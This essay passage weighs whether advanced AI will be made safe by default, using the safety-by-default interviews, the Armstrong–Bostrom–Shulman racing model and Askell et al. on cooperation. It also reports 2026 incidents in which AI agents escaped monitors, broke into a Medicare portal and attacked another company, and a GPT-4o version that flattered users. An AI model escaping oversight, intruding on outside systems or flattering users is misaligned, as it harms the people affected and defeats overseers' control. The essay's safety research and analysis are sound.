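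Shah gave the example of fairness, where a great deal of research followed once someone noticed that AI systems weren't particularly fair. Companies kept deploying AI in the meantime, and Shah thought this was right because the benefits outweighed the unfairness. The example only partly supports him. The research shows that people took the problem seriously, but a company can fund such research and still sell a product with a superficial fix.

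Adam Gleave, another Berkeley doctoral student, also expected researchers to work on safety once the dangers were obvious. But in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), he complained that researchers in the field had become almost obsessed with flashy results. He doubted that they would focus much on reliability until they faced strong commercial or outside pressure.

In *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, Bergal (2020), one of the interviewers, contrasts these views with those of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI. Her impression was that they expected human-level AI to arrive quickly, perhaps in a sudden jump, and expected people to have incentives to "hack around and redeploy" systems that went wrong. No study of negligence can test the first claim, because it is about the technology rather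 than conduct. The second claim, about how people would respond to failures, is close to the distinction between a patch and a repair in the definition of an adequate response to a warning.

Bergal noticed that many of the optimists' reasons weren't technical, and thought economists or sociologists might be better placed to judge them. She suggested looking at recent cases of people in technology fixing software problems, perhaps at the expense of short-term profit. Shah said that historical case studies, or analyses of how AI researchers deal with problems, could change his mind. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and fellow optimist, said he could learn from how well the relevant institutions solved similar problems. A count of careless releases and repeated failures would be evidence of this kind.

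### What the optimists claimed

The phrase "safety by default" suggests more confidence than most of them had. Shah said he only partially endorsed it. He gave a very rough 90% chance that, even without additional effort from longtermists (people who give great weight to the distant future), advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people. That leaves a 10% chance that it would, which would be an extraordinary risk in any other industry.

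Gleave gave a 20–30% chance that the field would solve the problem by default unless it was "completely careless", and about a 10% chance that the problem was as hard as MIRI believed. In the remaining 60–70% of cases, he thought dedicated work might affect the outcome, and he said it was worth doing.

Christiano agreed that the work was worthwhile, because the risk was large, neglected and tractable (AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*). In a summary of four of the interviews, Shah reports Christiano's estimate that AI risk reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, and that a concerted effort could cut the loss to 5%. The economist Robin Hanson came closest to opposing dedicated work. He wanted perhaps a hundred people to monitor the problem and thought most other effort should wait until it became clearer.

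All three safety researchers went on to do more of this work. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Christiano led a push for AI companies to adopt responsible scaling policies, an early kind of safety framework. Gleave now runs FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, and argues for combining several imperfect layers of protection. The Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety* calls his outlook "cautiously optimistic".

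Shah became head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. In an interview that the 80,000 Hours podcast published in June 2026, he still expected developers to see many problems in advance and deal with them. He also said the risk was plausible enough to justify significant effort. He spoke for himself, not for Google, and recorded the interview before that summer's incidents.

Some of Shah's account of working inside a developer supports the pessimists. Companies keep launch schedules as short as they can, so requiring tests before release gives staff a reason to make the tests fast. A model also has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once, and a change that makes it safer can unexpectedly make it worse at something else. Companies can do only a few things for safety at a time, so Shah advises outsiders to think of them as apathetic about it, though he believes they care.

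When a problem appears in a released model, he says, the quickest tools are mostly filters outside the model, because changing the model itself is slow and difficult. A filter that blocks a dangerous request can be a good safeguard, but it is usually a patch in the sense used earlier, because it leaves the model's tendency to answer such requests in place.

### A race that rewards cutting corners

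Developers might all prefer to be careful and still end up careless, because caution takes time and their rivals may not wait. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of when this happens.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. It chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first, so more caution makes a team slower. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

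Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with taking risks. A team can add at most 1 to its score by dropping every precaution. That will seldom make up for a lack of skill if µ is 10, but if µ is 0.5, even the weakest team can beat a fully cautious rival by taking no precautions.

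The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose there are n teams, and one of them lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, d. Its chance of winning rises by d/µ. Winning instead of letting an equally safe rival win is worth s × e, so the expected gain is d × s × e/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it d/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

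s = µ / (e × n), or 1 if that is smaller

With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, giving a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams would each choose 0.2, giving an 80% chance. In each case the choices form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

In the second case, each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams then take the most risks, because they have little chance of winning otherwise. In the third, every team knows everyone's capability. The strongest team always wins, but it has to take enough risk that the second team would gain nothing by undercutting it. Its safety level is its lead divided by e (again capped at 1), so a narrow lead is dangerous.

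The table applies the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues to a race in which µ is 2.

| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster if teams know no one's capability | If each knows only its own | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams, more enmity and more knowledge all tend to raise the risk, but there are exceptions. Extra teams can make the race safer if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With the importance of skill (µ) at 5 and enmity (e) at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks here, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the better of two. When µ and e are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know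 everyone's capability than only their own. For two teams with both values at 0.5, the risk is 67% if they know each other's capability and 78% if they don't.

Shah worried less about races than most safety researchers did. In his summary of the interviews, he argues that going a little faster gives a developer a little more influence over the future but slightly raises the risk of extinction, a bad trade even for a selfish developer. He therefore expected caution to be the equilibrium. This is consistent with the racing model, in which teams that know no one's capability, including their own, choose complete safety whenever µ is at least e × n. Shah and the pessimists can accept the same mathematics and still disagree about how much a developer gains by cutting corners.

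Shah said he would worry more if developers disagreed about whether the risk was real. The racing model leaves out this disagreement, because every team in the model knows exactly how dangerous its own AI is. An inadequate evaluation can lead a real team to believe wrongly that its AI is safe, and the team then has no reason to slow down. Inadequate evaluations could therefore make a race more dangerous even if no manager would knowingly accept more risk to go faster.

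The racing model also shows how every developer could be careless at once. When no team knows anyone's capability, they all choose the same level of safety, which may be low, so an assessor who only compared them with each other would find no fault.

Real developers don't run one race with a single finish. They also have to deal with customers, courts and regulators, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out.

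### Why customers, courts and regulators may not be enough

These outside pressures are the main reason most industries don't behave like the teams in the model. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue that each of these pressures is likely to be weaker for AI.

Customers can't easily tell how safe a complex model is, so they can't refuse to buy the dangerous ones or pay less for them. Waiting to see which models cause accidents is a poor strategy if an accident might be irreversible. The company may not know how safe its model is either. If its staff are overconfident, they will spend too little on safety even when their customers would pay for more.

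Lawsuits work best when a harm is easy to trace and the company can afford to pay for it. AI may cause harms so diffuse that no single company is clearly responsible, such as a loss of trust in what people read online. It may also cause harms so large that neither the company nor its insurer could cover them. Many victims, like Hugging Face when it was attacked, will be outsiders rather than customers, so they can't punish the company by leaving. California did sue OpenAI over that attack, but only four months later.

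Regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology, and they may act too slowly for systems that work much faster than people. Askell and colleagues add that companies can move to another country, so national rules might lead governments to compete for companies instead of making AI safer. California and the European Union have since introduced rules for frontier developers, but these still leave companies a lot of discretion.

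Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, yet they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have together raised safety standards to a level most people accept. If that is right, drugs are fairly safe partly because people worked for decades to build those institutions. AI that became safe in the same way would not have been made safe by default.

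Askell and colleagues' argument depends on a moderate advantage in moving first, which they concede may not exist. Companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They therefore present their analysis as a study of pessimistic scenarios rather than a prediction. They also think it implausible that companies care only about profit, and warn that treating companies as if they did can be self-fulfilling.

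"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" lists five conditions that make it easier for companies to be careful together, including trust and a low risk of loss for a company that is careful when its rivals aren't. Reliable assessments of negligence could help with trust, because a company that can see its rivals running their tests has less reason to skip its own. In the racing model, information about rivals' capabilities usually makes matters worse, but information about their precautions could help. An assessor should therefore be more willing to publish whether a company finished its tests than how well its unreleased model did on them.

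### How far ten releases should change someone's mind

Suppose an optimist thinks that 10% of frontier releases are careless, and a pessimist thinks that 40% are. A reader considers the two estimates equally likely to be right. Researchers then examine ten releases chosen at random and establish beyond doubt that three were careless (all figures are invented).

The chance of finding exactly three is 5.7% if the optimist is right and 21.5% if the pessimist is right. The reader's confidence in the optimist's hypothesis should therefore fall from 50% to 21% (5.7 divided by the sum of 5.7 and 21.5).

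Real researchers would have only verdicts based on an imperfect definition. Suppose assessors using it flag 80% of careless releases and clear 85% of careful ones, as in the earlier example. If 10% of releases are careless, the assessors will flag 21.5% of all releases, 8% correctly and 13.5% wrongly. If 40% are careless, the assessors will flag 41%. Three flags in ten releases is between these rates, so it fits both hypotheses about equally well.

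| Evidence | Chance if 10% are careless | Chance if 40% are careless | Probability of the 10% hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 truly careless | 5.7% | 21.5% | 21% |
| 3 of 10 flagged | 21.9% | 20.6% | 52% |
| 9 of 40 flagged | 14.8% | 0.7% | 95% |
| 16 of 40 flagged | 0.4% | 12.7% | 3% |

If assessors found three of ten releases negligent, a sensible reader should hardly change their mind. With 40 releases, a result close to what either hypothesis predicts would nearly settle the matter, even with the same imperfect definition. But 12 flags in 40 would still leave the reader at 56%, because the share is still 30%, which neither hypothesis explains well. The reader should then consider a rate between the two, such as 25%.

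The calculation treats the releases as a random sample of independent cases, so 40 releases from three developers would be weaker evidence than the table suggests. The famous cases of 2025 and 2026 are not such a sample.

### Whose work produced the care

Even solid evidence that only 10% of releases were careless wouldn't show that AI will be made safe by default, because the low rate might be the result of work many people are already doing to make developers careful. Google DeepMind has had a safety team for years, and Shah says the company didn't need to have one. Christiano and others pressed companies to adopt safety frameworks. Campaigners check system cards for broken promises, METR tests models, and California legislators passed SB 53.

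Shah's 2019 estimate was for a world without additional intervention from longtermists. Nobody can observe that world, partly because Shah, Christiano and Gleave kept intervening.

The confounder matters less when the evidence shows carelessness. If 40% of releases are careless despite this effort, the rate would probably be at least as high without it. Carelessness is therefore clearer evidence against safety by default than good conduct is for it.

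This reasoning assumes that dedicated effort doesn't make developers more careless, which some people in the field might dispute. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), some safety researchers counted the movement's support for the leading AI companies among its mistakes, because they thought it had led to racing. The interviewer warns that the sample wasn't necessarily representative, and nobody from MIRI took part. Dedicated staff could also do harm if other engineers start to treat safety as somebody else's job.

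Researchers can partly avoid the problem by comparing failures that ordinary incentives should fix with failures that those incentives wouldn't be expected to fix. Anyone using ChatGPT could see that one version of GPT-4o flattered its users, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within three days of its release. But OpenAI took at least 29 days after recording that an agent had broken into a Medicare portal in Australia to tell the agency responsible for the portal, and none of its customers could see that break-in.

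This is the pattern we would expect if Askell and colleagues are right. But two cases from one company are weak evidence, and the breach was harder to investigate than the flattery. Researchers could collect fifty problems, have someone who doesn't know the repair times judge which ones customers could have noticed, and then compare how quickly the two groups were fixed. If developers fixed the hidden problems as fast as the visible ones, that would suggest they don't depend on customers' complaints. It wouldn't show whether dedicated safety staff or ordinary engineers were responsible, so the researchers should also record who pushed for each fix.

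One could also compare companies with and without safety teams, but they probably differ in other ways, including how much their managers cared about safety in the first place. Studying a change at one company, such as the sudden departure of much of its safety staff, might be more informative.

### Careful failures and careless successes

A developer who takes reasonable care can still build a dangerous AI if the technical problem is too hard, and a careless developer may build a safe one if the problem is easy. Gleave's 2019 estimates allow for both levels of difficulty. He thought there was probably nothing anyone could do if the problem was as hard as MIRI believed, and that only complete carelessness would cause failure if it was easy. Developers' conduct would matter most between these extremes.

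The next table gives invented chances that developers eventually make advanced AI safe.

| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developers | 95% | 30% |
| Careless developers | 80% | 5% |

Someone who thinks the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard would put the chance of success at 62.5% if developers are careful and 42.5% if they are careless, a difference of 20 points. Learning how hard the problem is would change the estimate much more. If developers are equally likely to be careful or careless, the chance of success is 87.5% for an easy problem and 17.5% for a hard one, a difference of 70 points.

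To link this to the ten releases, we can treat the 10% hypothesis as "careful" and the 40% hypothesis as "careless". The starting estimate is 52.5%. Three truly careless releases would lower it to about 47%, while three flagged releases would leave it almost unchanged. Other invented figures could give a larger effect, but anyone who concludes from "developers are often careless" that "AI will not be safe" needs to say how hard they think the problem is.

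The record so far provides little evidence about whether AI will be made safe by default. Rohin Shah told 80,000 Hours that success at aligning today's models isn't much evidence about later ones, because the problems that first worried him haven't arrived. Those problems involve models whose arguments people struggle to follow, or whose reasoning is too alien to monitor. In an earlier interview, he said that nobody had very compelling arguments that AI would be dangerous by default, or that it would be safe by default (80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*).

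Care may also help developers discover how hard the problem is, because thorough testing makes them more likely to find convincing evidence of danger before they build something they can't control. Shah argues that such evidence would be the best way to persuade people to pause, since the main obstacle to a global pause is disagreement about the danger. The invented 30% for careful developers facing a hard problem could include cases in which they discovered the difficulty and stopped. Careless developers would miss that chance, so most of the harm from carelessness could come from leaving everyone too confident.

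### Two readings of 2025 and 2026

An optimist can point out that the failures of 2026 were the kind Shah predicted in 2019, serious enough to get attention but recoverable. Developers responded by pausing valuable work, extending monitoring and holding back launches. OpenAI also noticed September's escape far sooner than July's. The optimist can add that some of the pressure came from customers, reputation and ordinary lawsuits, which are part of the default.

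A pessimist can point out that OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July without extending its monitors to them, which is very close to working around a problem and redeploying. Agents escaped again the next day, and another escaped in September. A pessimist would also mention that Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, and that the visible improvements mostly came after journalists, state lawyers and outside investigators got involved.

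The restart in July is hard to reconcile with the optimistic view that researchers stop and learn from early failures. But pessimists have to explain why OpenAI spent the pause attacking its own defences and fixing what it found, after shelving one launch and stopping much of its work in September. A company interested only in appearances could have closed the single gap and resumed.

The two readings are fairly compatible if the order of events matters. OpenAI responded to agents' early escapes with patches, and began broader repairs only after agents had broken into another company and the public knew about it. If other developers behave the same way, they will fix serious problems, but usually after a visible accident. The industry could still produce safe AI if every kind of catastrophic failure first appears as an accident people can survive.

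This makes the speed of progress crucial. Shah's optimism always depended on gradual development, which gives developers time to learn from smaller failures. In his summary, he recalls giving a 70% chance of doom if progress came in a sudden jump, though he was far less sure of that figure than of his others. A pessimist who expects such a jump need only claim that developers start making repairs too late, not that they never make them.

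Most of this evidence comes from one company, OpenAI. To test the two readings, optimists and pessimists should write down what they expect before assessors examine the next year's records. An optimist might predict that developers will repair most near misses even when nobody outside the company hears about them, and that the rate of repeated escapes per million test runs will fall by half. A pessimist might predict that developers will patch the private near misses, but that the rate won't fall lastingly. Both should also state how much each result would change their estimate of how likely AI is to be safe. If no plausible result would change it, they probably disagree about the difficulty of the technical problem or the speed of progress, which further evidence about negligence won't settle.
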